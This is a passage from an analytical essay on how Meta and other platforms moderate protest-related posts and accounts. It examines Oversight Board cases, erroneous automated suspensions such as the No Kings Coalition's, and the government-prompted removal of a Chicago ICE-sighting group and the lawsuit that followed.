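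Meta allowed the slogan in January 2023 in the context of the ongoing protests in Iran and began reversing earlier penalties, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* reports that the Oversight Board then found about 30% more posts with the phrase on Instagram, but no statistically significant change in Facebook groups and pages. The Instagram increase suggests that the old guidance had suppressed a good deal of speech. However, the figure only compares posts before and after the change, and people may also have been posting the slogan more or less often as the protests developed.

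The exception covered one phrase in one country, so the formula still applied elsewhere. It later led to the removal of a post that accused Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, of illegal activities and included hashtags with calls for death. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, two human reviewers found a violation, and Meta called the removal an error only after the Board selected the case. The Board also noted that Meta treated Kishida as both a public figure and a high-risk person. Meta was more lenient about medium-severity threats against public figures, because people exaggerate, and stricter about calls for the death of high-risk persons. In its *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister*, Meta promised to explain in the public rule who counts as high-risk.

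Meta has since adopted another rule based on a word. The Intercept (2026) reported in April that Meta had revised its violence and incitement policy so that it could ban users or suppress comments when "antifa" appeared with "content-level threat signals". Requiring a threat signal makes the rule narrower than a ban on the word. But the Khamenei formula also had two conditions, and the second, the target's status, did not show whether the speaker was making a threat. The effect of the antifa rule will depend on how well its signals distinguish threats from ordinary political talk.

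### An insult under a post about Navalny

On 24 January 2021, a Facebook user in Russia posted about the previous day's protests in support of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A critic commented that the Moscow protesters were all schoolchildren, mentally "slow" and "shamelessly used", and later described people who had brought their grandparents as "morons". Another user, who claimed to be elderly and to have marched in Saint Petersburg, replied that many older and disabled people had been there too, and ended by calling the critic a "cowardly bot". The critic reported the reply, and Facebook removed it.

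Facebook's bullying rule prohibited "negative character or ability claims" about a private adult if the targeted person reported them. Internal guidance defined a character claim as a term attacking somebody's "mental or moral qualities". "Cowardly" fitted that definition, but Facebook did not count "bot" as a character claim. Facebook said it had the rule because bullying prevents people from feeling safe and respected.

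In *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia*, the Oversight Board accepted that the removal complied with the rule but found it unnecessary. The critic had joined a political argument voluntarily, used language at least as harsh as the protester's and felt safe enough to keep insulting the other side. This is a clear case of literal enforcement, because the published rule covered the comment without the need for a secret list. The Board did not say whether a person or software made the original decision, or who rejected the protester's appeal within four minutes.

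The critic's own comments make it hard to believe that removing the word "cowardly" protected anyone from bullying, though the Board never heard from the critic, so the comment's actual effect is unknown. Facebook also promised in its rationale to remove anything "meant to degrade or shame" a private individual. An insult degrades its target at least slightly, so the removal arguably did serve the rule's purpose, but that would mean the purpose is too broad.

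Facebook told the Oversight Board that it had weighed free expression against bullying when it drafted its rules, so that moderators could judge a reported comment by itself. This is what Schauer calls entrenchment, because the policy team settled the balance in advance. Requiring targets to report insults themselves spares a lot of harmless teasing from removal, but it also lets an opponent in a political quarrel get a protester's comment removed.

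The Board recommended that Facebook consider the social and political context of such insults. It also suggested the much simpler remedy of telling users when a single word had caused a removal, so that they could repost without it. The protester could then have reposted the description of who had marched in Saint Petersburg without a moderator having to judge a Russian political argument.

### One image from a poem

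In January 2025, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, criticized "radical feminism" and the "LGBT agenda" in a speech. A few days later, an Instagram user posted a poem as a carousel, a single post containing eight images of text. The poem rebuked people who ignored how government policy affected others and urged them to protest. The second image suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they were not gay, trans, women, retired or students. It referred to gay and trans people with slurs that LGBTQIA+ people in Argentina have also reclaimed.

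No user complained about the poem. Meta's software flagged the second of the eight images and sent only that one to a human reviewer, who removed it. A second reviewer upheld the decision. The software did not flag the fourth image, which contained one of the same slurs, so the rest of the poem stayed on Instagram.

Meta bans slurs but makes exceptions for people who use them in condemnation or in an empowering way, if the intent is clear. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* found that these exceptions covered the poem, but that a reviewer who saw only one image could hardly have known this. The main cause of the mistake was therefore missing context. Instagram had introduced carousels, which are posts with several images, more than eight years earlier, and the Board had already seen the same problem in a case about photographs of Indigenous women. The Board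 asked Meta to let reviewers see every image in a post.

Even a reviewer who saw all eight images might have removed the second one, because Meta's guidance let reviewers consider a writer's intent only when it was "clear on the face of the content". Meta's example was a post stating "I denounce the use of" the slur, and the poem contained no such sentence. Removing the image for that reason would have been literal enforcement of the rule. The Oversight Board concluded that either the hidden images or the restrictive guidance alone would have produced the wrong decision.

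Meta restricts reviewers in this way because it thinks guessing at intent invites subjectivity and bias. That concern is fair when reviewers judge strangers' motives quickly. It applies less to a poem that urges readers to protest on behalf of the people the slurs describe, since a reviewer can find the intent in the text.

### "Rats" and "mares" in a call to Cuban women

A moderator can also read a post too literally, which is a different mistake from enforcing a rule literally. The Oversight Board's *Call for women's protest in Cuba* (2023) concerns an Instagram video from July 2022, around the first anniversary of nationwide protests. A woman in the video called on other women to take to the streets and described Cuban men as "rats" and as "mares" carrying urinal pots because they had failed to defend people from repression. In Cuban Spanish, these insults imply cowardice.

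Meta's hate speech rule prohibited comparing people to supposedly inferior animals on the basis of their sex, because hate speech intimidates and excludes people and may promote violence. The rule allowed "qualified behavioral statements", which describe how particular people acted, for example during a historical event. A classifier flagged the video, which called for protest, and four successive human reviews found a violation, the last of them on appeal. A backlog between the second and third reviews kept the video up for more than seven months, and users had played it more than 90,000 times by the time Meta removed it.

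The Oversight Board blamed an "overly literal reading" of the insults and found that the woman was describing how Cuban men had behaved during the protests. By that reading, the removal was a misclassification, because the post fell within a written exception and so did not break the full rule. Meta had considered a "spirit of the policy" allowance but refused it, arguing that the video dehumanized men and so violated both the letter and the spirit of the policy, which would make the removal correct. Despite the Board's phrase, the removal was not literal enforcement under either interpretation.

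The Board's interpretation is more persuasive, since the woman was trying to shame men into joining the protests. But Meta made it hard for its reviewers to reach that interpretation. It told them to remove a statement if they could not tell whether it was qualified, and it sent Cuban posts to a general queue for Latin American Spanish. The senior team that could grant exceptions relied on translations and had no regional expertise of its own.

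### A prisoner's name and a mislaid exception

Rules on dangerous organizations often restrict what people may say about anyone on a list. In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founding member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Facebook's list of banned organizations and people included both Öcalan and the PKK, an armed group. The user wanted people to discuss ending Öcalan's isolation in a Turkish prison, and suggested protests, hunger strikes, legal action, reading groups and memes. The post did not mention the PKK, endorse violence or call for Öcalan's release.

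Instagram's parent company, then called Facebook, prohibited support or praise for people on the list in order to "prevent and disrupt real-world harm". Its software flagged the post, a human moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK, and a second moderator agreed.

While preparing its explanation for the Board, Facebook discovered that it already had an exception for such posts. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, its staff had written guidance that allowed people to discuss the conditions in which a banned person was held. The company failed to transfer this guidance to a new review system in 2018. It remained in a training annex, where moderators struggled to find it, and according to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, the reviewer in this case had no access to it.

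A missing exception best explains the removal, even though Facebook had once written that exception down. The Oversight Board argued that the post should have stayed up even without the 2017 guidance, because asking people to discuss solitary confinement is not support for a violent group. If so, the removal was also a misclassification. Facebook's internal definition of support left room for doubt because it included calls to do something that would further a banned group's "cause". With the mislaid guidance, moderators could have resolved that doubt without departing from the rule's wording.

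The exception had never appeared in the public rules, so users could not point out that moderators were ignoring it. Facebook told the Board that it could not work out how many posts it had removed wrongly in those three years. The Board also asked Facebook to check whether its classifiers had learned from those removals. At the end of June 2021, more than two months after restoring the post, Facebook still had not put the guidance back.

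### A police crest in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon version of the National Police crest. It showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata", meaning baton and kick. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the post, which had three views, after matching the picture to an entry in a bank of images associated with criminal organizations.

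Human reviewers had added the cartoon to the matching bank by mistake, although Meta's procedure required two of them to agree, and the bank then repeated their error. Meta and the Oversight Board, in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), both concluded that the image broke no rule. The case was not one of literal enforcement, because the cartoon did not fit the words of the policy.

Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of the appeals, or nearly 98%. These removals all repeated one obvious mistake, so the figure does not mean that 98% of removed protest cartoons are harmless. Oddly, five appeals failed even though the image was the same. The user whose case reached the Board seems to have been among the five. On that user's appeal, Meta stopped relying on its rule on dangerous organizations and upheld the removal under its rule on violence and incitement, which the cartoon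 did not break either.

Successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers but did not remove the cartoon from the bank, and it was still there a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. Meta only then reversed the remaining removals, including those that users had never appealed. It barred the Board from publishing the total, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the affected users had appealed. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* later described early tests of a "hygiene sweep", a tool that uses appeals to find the common cause behind false positives.

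### What people decided and what software decided

The six main Board cases involve software at different points, and they have several causes.

| Protest post | How Meta came to act on it | Human decisions against the post | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khamenei cartoon | A user reported it | 1 | Literal enforcement |
| "Cowardly bot" | The target reported it | Not specified | Literal enforcement |
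| Argentine poem | Software flagged one image | 2 | Missing context |
| Cuban video | A classifier flagged it | 4 | Misclassification, if the Board is right |
| Öcalan picture | Software flagged it | 2 | Missing exception |
| Colombian cartoon | A matching bank removed it | Reviewers had banked the image | Error in a matching bank |

Human reviewers made nine decisions against the Khamenei, Argentine, Cuban and Öcalan posts. Software selected three of those posts for review, but people judged them to be violations. One of the three was the Argentine poem, which nobody had complained about. In the one case where software certainly removed a post by itself, it was copying an earlier human mistake.

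These cases therefore give little support to the idea that literal enforcement began with automation. Meta's guidance required the reviewer who removed the Khamenei cartoon to apply a formula, and did not allow the reviewer to consider what the slogan meant. A model following the same formula would also have removed the cartoon. A model that could see all eight images might have done better on the Argentine poem, and one that knew Cuban slang well might have understood the "mares", but deciding the Öcalan post correctly required someone to find a lost document.

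### Rebecca Solnit's suspension

The cause of a removal often remains unknown when the Board has not taken the case. On Monday 9 June 2025, the American writer Rebecca Solnit posted an essay on Facebook about violence and the protests in Los Angeles against immigration arrests. By Tuesday, Facebook had suspended her account. Kirkus Reviews' *Rebecca Solnit Temporarily Banned From Facebook* quotes her view that the company acted because of the essay, which she said "in no way advocates for" violence.

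Solnit appealed, and Facebook replied that the account still broke its rules and that no further review was possible. On Wednesday, the San Francisco Chronicle published an article about the suspension. Facebook restored the account within half an hour, according to SFist's *Facebook Bans and the Un-Bans Author Rebecca Solnit's Account* (2025), and a Meta spokesperson said the suspension, which had lasted about a day, was an error.

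SFist blamed artificial intelligence based on Meta's general statement that AI is central to content review, which does not establish what happened to this account. The timing makes a connection with the essay plausible. A literal reading of the essay's passages about violence could have caused the suspension, as could a misclassification or a mistaken human review. But Facebook's notice cited "account integrity" rather than the rule on violence, so the company may have been reacting to something about the account itself. Meta never explained which signal or reviewer led to the decision, so nobody outside the company can classify the case.

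## Suspensions set off by bursts of activity, software tools and identity checks

Facebook's notice to Rebecca Solnit cited "account integrity", a category that concerns an account as a whole rather than any one post. Platforms have many rules of this kind, covering how fast an account posts, what software its owners use and whether they are who they claim to be. Software can enforce most of these rules without reading a word that anybody wrote. Four of them cause particular trouble for organizers. Their wording differs between platforms, but they broadly work like this:

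| Rule against | What it forbids | What it is for | How organizing resembles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | Sending unwanted or repetitive material in bulk | Keeping feeds usable and stopping scams | Hundreds of members post the same strike notice within an hour |
| Scraping | Using software to collect data from the site in bulk | Protecting users' data and the platform's servers | A volunteer uses a tool to find every march under a hashtag |
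| Inauthentic behaviour | Using fake accounts, or hiding who runs them, to mislead people | Stopping a few people from posing as a crowd | Several people run one account, and supporters copy its text |
| Impersonation | Posing as another person or organization | Protecting whoever is copied and whoever might be fooled | Twenty branches use the same name and logo |

Platforms watch behaviour because abuse often comes in bulk. A scammer with 5,000 fake accounts can easily reword a message, but will struggle to hide that they all send something in the same minute. Counting messages also works equally well in every language, and the count doesn't depend on whether a slogan is left-wing or right-wing.

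A busy day of organizing can produce the same numbers. Suppose a platform suspends any account that makes requests at more than three times its usual rate, where a request means loading a post, profile or hashtag. The depot workers' account normally makes 50 requests an hour. On the morning of the strike, committee members look up other branches and read replies, and the platform suspends the account for making 200 requests an hour, four times its usual rate. A local newspaper that makes 400 requests an hour every day is never suspended under this rule, although it makes twice as many requests as the union does at its busiest. A fixed limit of 1,000 requests an hour would spare both, but a scraper who knew the limit could spread the work over many accounts.

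Spam filters may cause a similar problem when a campaign's supporters all share one link. In May 2024, Facebook blocked a link to a 30-minute video promoting Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a US presidential candidate. According to SAN's *RFK Jr. accuses Big Tech of censoring latest ad*, Meta said it had wrongly flagged the link as spam and unblocked it within hours. It is unclear whether mass sharing caused the flag.

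### The No Kings suspension

The No Kings Coalition organizes protests against President Donald Trump. On Saturday 17 October 2026, it held its fourth national day of action, this time to encourage early voting in the 3 November midterm elections. The coalition counted nearly 3,000 events across all 50 states and Washington, with millions of participants. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that the coalition's Instagram account went down at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events.

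The suspension hid the No Kings Coalition's Instagram account from the public and locked out its administrators. Meta took about 90 minutes to respond, according to the coalition's letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (No Kings Coalition, 2026). The account became visible again at 3:03 p.m., and Meta admitted by email that it had taken it offline wrongly. The administrators regained full access at 5:33 p.m., according to a coalition statement quoted in Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), a Bloomberg story, or at 5:41, according to the letter. For about two and a half hours, the coalition could not add new posts, though supporters could read its old ones.

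The coalition demanded that same day that Meta make sure this never happened again "to any account" (DeFrank, 2026, *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*). Just after 6 p.m., Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, called the shutdown an error and apologized. Stone said that accounts can trigger automated systems when they "post, share or comment at very high frequencies", and that the No Kings account had done so in the lead-up to the day. The organizers replied that they had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours, though they had also livestreamed to thousands of people. Both statements appear in Legum (2026), *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*.

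On Sunday, Stone gave a different explanation for the suspension, saying that Meta's security systems had detected a tool that used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to go through profiles, posts and hashtags. The tool had worked in intense bursts at about four times the normal rate, which looked more like a bot than a person browsing. Stone added that an automated review about an hour later had found that the account should not have been suspended. Meta then restored the account, but took longer to give the administrators their access back.

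Bloomberg described Sunday's statement as clarifying Saturday's, while Legum pointed out that the two differ. Meta first said the account had been posting too fast, which is a sign of spam, and then that it had been reading too fast, which is a sign of scraping, or taking other users' data. There may be an innocent reason for the change, since a spokesperson answering within hours might name the usual cause before engineers have checked the logs. But the organizers seem to have been right that posting was not the problem.

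Stone did not say which Claude tool it was, who was running it or why. The coalition wrote its letter the day after Stone's second statement and did not mention Claude. It asked which actions had broken which policies and whether Meta would release its enforcement logs.

Meta has confirmed that its software suspended the account by mistake, that the reading activity triggered the suspension and that an automated review reversed it. The coalition doubted that this was the full explanation. It asked whether the Trump administration had contacted Meta about the protests, and why the hashtag #NoKings stopped bringing up posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. It also attributed the account's return to public backlash. Legum asked Meta about contact with the administration too, and the company responded only by pointing to Stone's second statement. That response is weak evidence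 of outside pressure, but the coalition had some reason for suspicion, because a year earlier Meta had removed a Facebook page called "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland" at the Justice Department's request.

On 20 October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) publicly criticized Meta, saying its mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. They also said it was unclear why No Kings was not in cross-check, a program that lets Meta guarantee human review before it acts against important civic accounts. A human reviewer would probably have noticed that the account belonged to the organizers of that day's marches. But cross-check depends on a list, so it helps groups that Meta already considers important, which are unlikely to include a small union branch.

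The coalition made a broader request, for a guarantee that a person would review every automated action on midterm-related content within an hour. Wallace reports that Meta told a court in Brazil that month that it was giving presidential campaigns' ad accounts human review within two hours. A one-hour limit would have made little difference to when the No Kings account reappeared, if Meta is right about the timing of its automated review, but it might have shortened the administrators' lockout considerably.

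### Whether the trigger enforced a rule literally

According to Meta, the software counted requests, and neither a person nor a model judged anything the coalition had written. This is quite different from removing "We'll choke this depot" because it contains a listed verb. But rules can be enforced literally against accounts as well as posts, and a numerical threshold is a very precisely worded rule, like a speed limit.

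If Meta's rule forbids automated reading and a Claude tool was doing the reading, the account broke the rule. Stone's statement that the traffic "resembled" a bot's is then oddly cautious, since software was making the requests. Stopping the tool served the rule's purpose if the tool was copying the profiles of thousands of supporters, because it protected their data. But if the tool was looking for local marches to publicize, the suspension would be literal enforcement, since it protected nobody's privacy and four times one account's normal traffic seems unlikely to strain Instagram's servers.

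Alternatively, Meta's rule may forbid only abusive scraping, with speed as one warning sign. In that case, the software misclassified fast but permitted activity as abusive. Meta's apology fits this interpretation slightly better, because the company called the suspension an error and not the correct application of an awkward rule. However, Meta uses the word "error" for many kinds of reversal, so the apology is weak evidence.

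Even if the tool was scraping abusively, Meta did not need to hide the account. It could have refused the tool's requests, slowed them down or asked an administrator to confirm what was going on. Locking out the tool may have served the rule's purpose, but hiding the coalition's own posts almost certainly did not, because scraping does harm through the data an account collects. Hiding an account makes more sense when somebody may have hijacked it, but Stone did not suggest that.

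The word "bot" is another example of open texture, because AI assistants make it harder to apply. Rule-writers could once assume that software reading hundreds of profiles belonged to a spammer or a data broker. Now an assistant may produce the same bursts of requests when a volunteer asks it to find every march in Ohio.

The case is poor evidence about language-model moderators, although Wallace describes it alongside Meta's move from human reviewers to language models. Even a model that interpreted every protest slogan correctly could have prevented the suspension only if Meta had used it to check the account before the trigger took effect. The Oversight Board's co-chairs want automated tools to account for language, nuance and political context, but of these only the political context, that a national protest was under way, would have helped here.

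### A Senate candidate's page

Ten days after the No Kings suspension, Instagram took down "Latinos Con Angie", a page that Angie Nixon's campaign for the US Senate in Florida had created to reach Latino voters. Wallace reports that Meta blamed its automated systems for this mistake as well.

Nixon, a Democratic state representative, was holding a get-out-the-vote rally in Osceola County, and the campaign was posting from it when its Instagram page disappeared. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that Instagram told the campaign the account, "or activity on it", did not follow its standards on account integrity. Instagram gave the campaign until 25 April 2027 to appeal, although the election was a week away. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate's Instagram Page?* that Nixon reported the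 page was back an hour later.

Rapid posting from a rally could set off a behaviour trigger, and so could several campaign workers logging in to one account from the same field. The phrase "or activity on it" would fit either case. Carbonaro reports that the 50501 Movement, which organizes protests against Trump's second administration, instead pointed to the earlier No Kings suspension as a sign that Meta had not made a mistake. The movement also complained that Meta had failed to answer the substance of two letters from the coalition.

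### Identity checks and unexplained removals

Three earlier cases involved rules about identity or no stated rule. In each, the platform confirmed much less than the group inferred.

| Page or account | What the platform confirmed | What the group or its lawyers inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand Up to Racism, Facebook, January 2025 | Facebook cited impersonation, and Meta later called the removal an error | Facebook was reacting to a post about Elon Musk |
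| Romanian Tribune, Facebook, from October 2024 | Meta's systems wrongly flagged the administrators for inauthentic behaviour | Meta was targeting political speech |
| United Voices of the World, Facebook, June 2024 | Facebook cited its Community Standards, then restored the page on appeal | Automated moderation removed the page, in a "corporate crackdown" |
| United Voices of the World, X, January 2024 | X refused to restore the account | The same |

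Stand Up to Racism is one of Britain's biggest anti-racism organizations. In *Facebook removes, then reinstates, page of British anti-racism organisation*, Demony (2025) quotes a notice in which Facebook told the group that it had reviewed the page again and confirmed the violation. So a second check, by a person or by software, had repeated the mistake. The page belonged to the organization it named, and it is hard to see whom it could have been impersonating, so misclassification is much more likely than literal enforcement.

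The day before news of the removal broke, the group had posted a picture of Musk making a hand gesture that critics likened to a Nazi salute. The group could be right that this post led to the removal but wrong about the motive. Impersonators often use photographs of famous people, so the picture might have made an identity check more likely to flag the page. This is only a guess, because Facebook gave no more specific reason in its notice.

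The Romanian Tribune is a Christian newspaper for Romanians living abroad, so its case concerns publishing more than civic organizing. It is relevant here because the newspaper's page went down over a finding about the people who ran it. Meta told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service, that the cause was a technical error unrelated to any content. The page, which had about 6,100 followers, stayed down for six months. Its editors appealed several times until the appeal button disappeared, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative legal group that represented them. Meta restored the page after the group sent a letter alleging breach of contract and hinting at a lawsuit.

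Groups that share an account among many volunteers are more exposed to this kind of mistake. Suppose each administrator has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged in a given year, and one flag is enough to remove the page. A page with ten administrators then has a nearly 10% chance of removal (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>), compared with 1% for a page with one.

The Tribune's lawyers based their charge of discrimination on earlier removals of its posts about COVID-19 and a Romanian referendum on marriage. If the lawyers described those removals accurately, they depended on the posts' content. But they do not establish why the platform suspended the page, because a platform can treat a newspaper's posts unfairly and also misidentify its administrators.

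Less is known about United Voices of the World (UVW), a British union of mostly migrant, low-paid workers that used social media to raise tens of thousands of pounds for strikes. In *AI moderation silences migrant cleaners’ union, shuts down Facebook and X/Twitter accounts*, UVW blamed automated tools but also accused the companies of a crackdown. These explanations differ on whether the shutdowns were deliberate or happened without anybody's attention. Neither platform gave a cause that would support one over the other. Facebook cited its Community Standards, which cover everything from spam to threats.

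The union had 13,000 followers on Facebook and more than 20,000 on X, and its Facebook page held ten years of campaign records. It complained that it could not afford the paid accounts that come with human support. It said at first that Facebook had given it no right of appeal, but it did appeal. UVW (2024) announced on 11 July that the page was back, about two weeks after it had disappeared. The union never recovered its old X account and had to start a new one.

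### What the timing can prove

When a behaviour trigger causes a suspension, the suspension's bad timing is weaker evidence of censorship than organizers often think. A company that wanted to silence a protest would act on the day of the protest, but a trigger that responds to bursts of activity would also go off that day.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially considers deliberate suppression and a faulty trigger equally likely. If suppression had a 90% chance of falling on the main day of action and a faulty trigger had a 70% chance, learning the date would raise the probability of suppression only from 50% to about 56%. Timing is stronger evidence with identity checks, because there is no obvious reason for these to go wrong on a busy day. The post about Musk therefore deserves more attention than the date of the No Kings suspension, even though it reveals nothing about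 anyone's motive.

The groups also suspect opposite biases. Legum places the No Kings case in a series of errors that affected Trump's critics, including Albanian protesters whose accounts Instagram had "disabled by mistake" a month earlier. The Romanian Tribune's lawyers thought Meta was suppressing conservative views. One would expect software that ignores politics to make mistakes on both sides, but such mistakes do not rule out bias, because Meta's political loyalties may have changed between 2024 and 2026. Groups that suspect persecution are also more likely to go to the press.

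A comparison with non-political accounts would be more informative. A football club's fan account also has many administrators, supporters who copy its posts and a burst of activity on one day. If Instagram suspends such accounts on match days as often as it suspends protest accounts on days of action, the triggers are probably the cause. Only the platforms have the records to make that comparison. Wallace cites a finding by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, that the platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

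## Cases where the purpose of the rule is itself disputed

The purpose of rules against exposing people is more disputed than that of a limit on requests, which few people question even if they dispute how Meta applies it. If a platform removes a photograph of an immigration officer making an arrest, one person will say the removal protected somebody from attack, and another will say it hid an official from the public. They can agree on every fact about the photograph and still put its removal in different cells of the grid of words and purpose, because they disagree about which harm the rule exists to prevent.

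Meta's *Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime* policy is one such rule. Its published aim is "to prevent and disrupt offline harm and copycat behavior", and it prohibits "facilitating, organizing, promoting or admitting to" certain criminal or harmful activities. In the same statement, Meta allows users to "draw attention to harmful or criminal activity" they have seen or suffered, if they are not calling for or coordinating harm.

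Under its *Privacy Violations* policy, Meta removes any post that "shares, offers, or solicits personally identifiable information" or other private details if this could lead to physical or financial harm. The stated aim is to protect users' privacy, though Meta recognizes that private information sometimes becomes public. When Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on home addresses, in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on Sharing Residential Information*, it called access to addresses an important tool for journalism and civic activism and wrote that the policy "creates tension between our values of voice and safety".

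### Warning the neighbours in Chicago

Kassandra Rosado, who sells jewelry around Chicago, started the Facebook group ICE Sighting-Chicagoland in January 2025. Members reported where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for deportation. According to the *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the group's removal, the group stayed small until September, when ICE began a surge of arrests in the city. By mid-October it had 84,000 members according to Common Dreams' *Siding With Trump, Facebook Suspends Chicago Community Group Issuing ICE Alerts*, and nearly 100,000 according to Rosado.

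On Sunday 12 October, Laura Loomer, an activist with influence in the White House, wrote on X that such pages "are getting people killed" and suggested that the Justice Department contact Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook disabled the group on Monday, according to Rosado, or on Tuesday, according to Pam Bondi, then the attorney general. Bondi announced that Facebook had acted "following outreach" from the department.

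Fortune's *Meta bends to federal pressure, deletes ICE surveillance watchdog page* (2025), an Associated Press story, reports that Meta confirmed removing the group at the department's request, but the statement it quotes mentions only Meta's "policies against coordinated harm". According to Rosado, when reporters asked about a request, a spokesperson declined to comment and pointed them to Bondi's post.

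Officials defended the removal on grounds of officer safety. Bondi said people were using the group to "dox and target" ICE agents (doxing means publishing personal details that help others find someone). ICE's acting director had accused the makers of ICEBlock, a phone app for reporting sightings, of "inviting violence" against officers. Apple, which removed several such apps that October, told two developers that location information "can be used to harm such officers individually or as a group". This argument does not depend on the intentions of whoever posts a sighting, because one violent reader in a group of 84,000 people would be enough to endanger an officer.

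Rosado and her supporters also argued that members wanted to stay safe by avoiding places where officers might hurt or arrest them. Rosado cites reports of officers detaining citizens and shooting two people in the Chicago area that autumn. Her lawyers added that the US Constitution protects the right to record law enforcement in public, and that ICE itself posts pictures of arrests and names the streets where they happened. *Meta Removes ICE-Sightings Group After DOJ Outreach* (Billings, 2025) quotes ICEBlock's creator, Joshua Aaron, comparing the app to drivers warning each other about speed traps. The Department of Homeland Security claimed that assaults on ICE officers had risen by 1,000%, but Billings found little evidence connecting assaults to apps or groups.

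Each side can say that it wants to prevent offline harm, which is the purpose Meta published. Meta allows users to draw attention to harmful activity, but this doesn't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about whether an ICE arrest is harmful.

### The undercover clause

Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan told the Chicago Sun-Times that the group had broken a clause against "outing the undercover status" of law enforcement personnel. As Common Dreams quotes it, the clause covers content that contains "the agent's name, their face or badge" along with the agent's organization, the operation or an explicit mention of undercover status. Before Meta widened the clause in 2023, naming an officer's agency did not count.

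A hypothetical post that reads "Two ICE vans outside the laundromat, 8:10 a.m. Avoid 26th Street" contains no name, face or badge, so it does not fit the clause, and removing it on that ground would be a misclassification. A second hypothetical post is a photograph of an officer with an uncovered face and a vest marked "ICE". It shows a face and an organization, so it arguably fits, although the clause's punctuation leaves it unclear whether a post must also give the officer's name. Whether removing the photograph would be literal enforcement depends on what the clause is for.

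| If the clause exists to protect | Then removing the photograph | And the removal is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cover of officers working in secret | Achieves nothing, since the vest already shows whom the officer works for | Literal enforcement |
| Any officer from attack | Helps, if somebody would have used the picture to find the officer | Correct, if the danger is real |
| Everybody from physical harm, residents included | May protect the officer but leave residents without a warning | Disputed, even among people who agree on the risks |

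The first reading is the most natural one for a clause about undercover status. Billings effectively adopts it by arguing that ICE agents, whose agency was advertising its arrests, had "hardly been undercover". A defender of the removal could reply that many officers plainly wanted to hide their identities, since they wore masks and drove unmarked vehicles, but an officer who hides his face while making an arrest in the street is not undercover in the usual sense. Meta could end this part of the argument by publishing a reason for the clause itself, since "offline harm" is broad enough to support all three rows.

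Even if some posts fitted the clause, Meta needed a further reason to remove the whole group. Facebook told Rosado that the group "went against the Community Standards multiple times". Rosado says in her complaint that Facebook had removed only five posts, out of thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments, and had described them as violations by participants that "don't hurt your group". She also says that neither she nor her volunteer moderators wrote or approved any of the five. Meta's policy is to remove groups whose moderators repeatedly write or approve violating posts. If she is right, the removal did not fit the wording of that policy, so it was not literal enforcement, whichever view of the rule's purpose is correct. This is one side's account, however, and Meta did not tell her or the press which posts it had relied on.

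### A tip or a threat

Contact from a government amounts to pressure only when the official's power affects the platform's decision. An official may also report a post as any user might, and the platform may then judge it in the usual way. The test is whether Meta would have removed the group if an ordinary member of the public had sent the same complaint.

Comparison with similar groups suggests that Meta would not have removed Rosado's first group if officials had not complained about it. Fortune reports that dozens of similar groups, some with thousands of members, were still visible on the evening of Bondi's announcement. Rosado started a second group on the day she lost the first, and by February 2026 it had about 50,000 members. If reporting officers' whereabouts broke the rule, the second group broke it more consistently, because Rosado allowed only posts of sightings there. Meta may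 have thought the second group safer because she had begun to vet new members, but more likely, it removed the first group because of the officials' complaint.

Critics also point to Meta's general wish to please the Trump administration, and Rosado's lawyers recall that Trump threatened Zuckerberg with "life in prison" during the 2024 campaign. That motive explains less than the contact does, because it applied equally to the dozens of groups that Meta left up.

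Nothing indicates that software disabled the group. The court that heard Rosado's case later told the government to notify the people at Meta whom officials had contacted about the group, which suggests that a person made the decision. A classifier may have found some of the five posts, but the case has little to do with how automated moderators read rules.

### What the lawsuit settled

In February 2026, Rosado and the company behind Eyes Up, an app that stores videos of ICE operations, sued Bondi and Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security. They argued that the officials had violated the First Amendment by coercing Facebook and Apple. On 17 April, Judge Jorge Alonso found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. In a passage quoted by the Miami Herald, he wrote that the officials' statements might not be direct threats of prosecution but were "intimations of a threat".

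Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 5 May, forbids officials to pressure Facebook to keep the group offline and requires them to send Meta a copy, but it does not require Facebook to restore anything. In August the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. On 12 November the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that the agreement ended the litigation and that the Department of Homeland Security had earlier maintained that such apps are illegal and endanger officers.

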